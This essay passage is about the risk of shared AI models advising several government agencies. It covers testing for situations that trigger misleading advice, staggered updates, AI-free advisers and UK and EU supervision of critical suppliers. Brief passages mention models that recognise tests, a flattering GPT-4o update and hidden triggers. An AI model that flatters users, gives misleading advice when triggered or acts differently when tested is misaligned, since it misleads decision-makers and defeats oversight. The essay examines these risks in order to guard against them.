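Records of which AI model each adviser used are less useful if they are wrong or incomplete. An analyst may not report that she consulted an assistant on her own phone, especially if she expects criticism for it. The supplier of an assistant may not say which model it runs, or may change the model without notice. Two products with different names may share a model or have learned from the same one. Automatic logs would be more reliable than memory, but a hostile state with access to a central store of them could learn which model to attack and which questions the agencies were asking.

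### Testing situations instead of averages

The minister can't tell from an average error rate whether a model's mistakes are scattered or concentrated in a few situations. To find out, testers need to ask the model about the same situation many times.

Suppose people testing the model can run 1,000 consultations and ask about 50 situations 20 times each. A situation that triggers misleading advice 90 per cent of the time will produce about 18 misleading answers out of 20, which would be hard to miss.

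The drawback is that they test only 50 situations instead of 1,000. If they choose the 50 at random and find no trigger, up to about 6 per cent of situations could still contain one (at 95 per cent confidence). They would need to test about 300 situations without finding a trigger to bring that figure down to 1 per cent. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on situations where a mistake would be most harmful, such as a sudden mobilisation, and to vary the features most likely to act as triggers, such as the date, the countries involved and the stakes.

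Rewording a question helps to find wording that triggers a misleading answer. An analyst asking about troop movements could write one version as though she expected an exercise and another as though she expected an attack. If the answer matches the expectation each time, it depends on her wording and is not evidence of what the troops are doing. But a model with a blind spot about the event itself may give the same wrong answer to every version, so a consistent answer is only weak evidence that the model is right.

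A stronger test is to remove a piece of evidence and ask the model again. If its answer changes from "exercise" to "attack" without the calendar, the analyst knows that the original answer depended on the calendar and can find out who published it. This takes minutes and would have exposed the mistake in the invented case.

Testing must continue after an agency starts using a model. Shelby notes that services usually monitor whether a system responds, but an AI model can deteriorate while still responding on time. In his example, a firm uses a model to score loan applications. If the firm starts lending to a new kind of customer, the scores may become steadily less accurate while every measure of availability remains perfect. Shelby recommends checking such models regularly against questions with known answers and deciding in advance how many errors would make the firm stop using them.

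Regular checks of this kind are better at catching a general decline than a rare trigger. Models can also recognise tests, which is a particular problem when the crises are invented. Testers could disguise the questions as ordinary work but could not be sure the disguise had worked.

### Staggering updates

If all five agencies install a new version of a model on the same day, a fault in it reaches all of them at once. Instead, two agencies could update immediately while the other three wait a month. A fault that appeared only in the new version would then affect only two of the five during that month. Agencies that waited even two weeks would have avoided the flattering update to GPT-4o.

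Staggering also lets the agencies run a weekly test, in which they put the same questions to both versions and investigate any answers that changed. This would require little work beyond the extra consultations.

But the versions will share most of their faults, so the delay protects only against new ones. It can also do harm when an update repairs a dangerous fault, because the three agencies that wait will keep using the faulty version. They would need an exception for urgent repairs, and someone would have to decide whether a repair was safe enough to install without the delay. The arrangement also works only if the supplier lets customers stay on an old version.

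### Keeping some advisers away from AI

An adviser who never consults a model cannot receive bad advice directly from it. How much this helps depends on what the minister does when that adviser disagrees with the others.

Suppose four agencies repeat the answer of a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, while a fifth works without AI and is right 80 per cent of the time. The fifth agency can change the minister's decision only if she weighs its report separately instead of following the majority. If she starts with even odds and the four agencies say "exercise", the odds in favour of an exercise are 49 to 1. They rise to 196 to 1 if the fifth agrees and fall to about 12 to 1 if it says "attack". With the costs used earlier, she should call up the reserves unless the odds are better than 100 to 1, so she can leave them at home only if the fifth agency agrees.

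An AI-free adviser should be one of the best available. If he is right only 60 per cent of the time, his agreement raises the odds to just 74 to 1, and she should call up the reserves whatever he reports. Berger and colleagues' results also support choosing a skilled adviser. When the second person in their confirmation tree was among the strongest performers, the tree beat ordinary AI advice by 5.6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the first person's ability. When the second person was among the weakest, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse.

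Advisers need to practise judging cases themselves to keep that skill. Berger and colleagues warn that people may lose it if they rely on AI for too long. Shelby argues that human staff are a real backup for an AI system only if the firm employs enough of them, keeps them competent to work without AI and lets them practise. In his example, a firm has an AI assistant for customers and a call centre as the backup. The better the assistant works, the more tempting it is to cut the call centre until it could no longer cope alone.

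An agency could rotate its senior analysts through work done without AI, or keep a small team that works without it for the few questions where a mistake would be disastrous. These analysts would be slower and often less accurate than colleagues who use an AI assistant. They would also raise many false alarms. In the example, when the fifth agency disagrees with the others, it is wrong about 12 times in 13. The minister would have to keep listening to it after a long run of mistaken warnings, and the agency would have to keep promoting the analysts who gave them.

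An adviser who works without AI isn't necessarily independent. He may read a summary that a colleague wrote with a model, or expect an exercise for the same reasons as everyone else. He needs the original evidence and should reach his conclusion before he sees the other reports.

### What supervisors can do

Individual agencies can't easily see how many others depend on the same supplier, but a regulator can. The clearest examples come from finance.

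In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. According to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, they cover companies in the Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle groups. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can demand information from these suppliers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. These regulators oversee only the services that the financial system depends on, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

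The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the Treasury later added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties. None of the nine companies now on the list is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. The cloud companies on the list help deliver AI services, but supervising them for resilience will not show whether the models give good advice.

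The European Union has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, and had designated 19 suppliers by the time of Linklaters' article. The EU's three financial supervisors began the selection with the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have to keep, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027. Such registers can show that 50 banks buy from the same company, but not whether the banks' analysts asked its model the same question or whether a rival's model would have given the same wrong answer.

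Stress tests are at an earlier stage. *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England will add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 test of operational resilience, which concerns cyberattacks and disrupted services.

Another Bank exercise, the "system-wide exploratory scenario", could come closer to the minister's problem because it examines how firms' reactions to a shock affect one another. AI is one possible topic for the next round, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Officials worry that trading agents could make a crisis worse by responding to it in similar ways. But the article's sources were anonymous, and one said the Bank had not decided.

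The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that advances in AI are deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that recent cloud outages at Microsoft and Google led the Bank to advise firms against relying on one supplier of critical software. Using several suppliers helps more with outages than with shared misjudgements.

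A supervisor could test for shared misjudgements by giving several firms the same realistic case file, with one false document in it, and counting how many of their reports repeated the error. The firms would use their usual AI assistants and staff, so the test would show both how many models accepted the error and how often staff failed to catch it. None of the British or EU measures described here includes such a test, and they apply only to finance, so they would not cover the minister's agencies.

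### When a common model is better

All these remedies have drawbacks, and sometimes it is better for everyone to use the same model. The strongest reason is that if one model is much more accurate than the others, advisers who are made to use a worse one will make more mistakes in their individual work.

The accuracy required of the shared model depends on how the decision-maker uses the advisers' reports. The table shows the error rate the model would have to stay below if all the advisers repeated its answer.

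| Advisers without the model | She reads one report | She follows the majority of five | She acts on any one warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wrong 10% of the time, independently | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Each wrong 20% of the time, independently | 20% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Each wrong 20% of the time, latent correlation 0.6 | 20% | 16% | 3.6% |

If each decision depends on a single report, as when a doctor sees a patient alone, the most accurate model is the best choice. It is often also the best choice for a majority vote among advisers who already tended to make the same mistakes. For independent advisers whose warnings the minister takes one at a time, almost no model would be accurate enough.

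A common model is also easier to test. If an organisation tests a model in 1,000 situations and finds no triggers, it can be fairly confident that triggers affect no more than 0.3 per cent of situations. If it divides those tests evenly among five models and again finds none, the limit for each model is 1.5 per cent. The five models might still be safer together if their triggers were different.

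Finally, when all advisers use the same model, one repair fixes a fault for everyone. With five models, five developers may have to find and fix similar faults, and some will be slower than others. But someone has to notice the fault first, and an organisation that uses only one model loses one way of doing so, which is to see where models disagree. It could cheaply regain some of this ability by running a second model in the background and investigating when the two disagree.

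A common model therefore suits frequent, reversible work where mistakes are noticed quickly, such as sorting customers' complaints or checking invoices. A faulty model might mishandle thousands of invoices, but the firm would notice when its accounts failed to balance and could correct the errors. The minister's question about the border, however, arises rarely, and if she doesn't call up the reserves before an attack, fixing the model afterwards will be too late.
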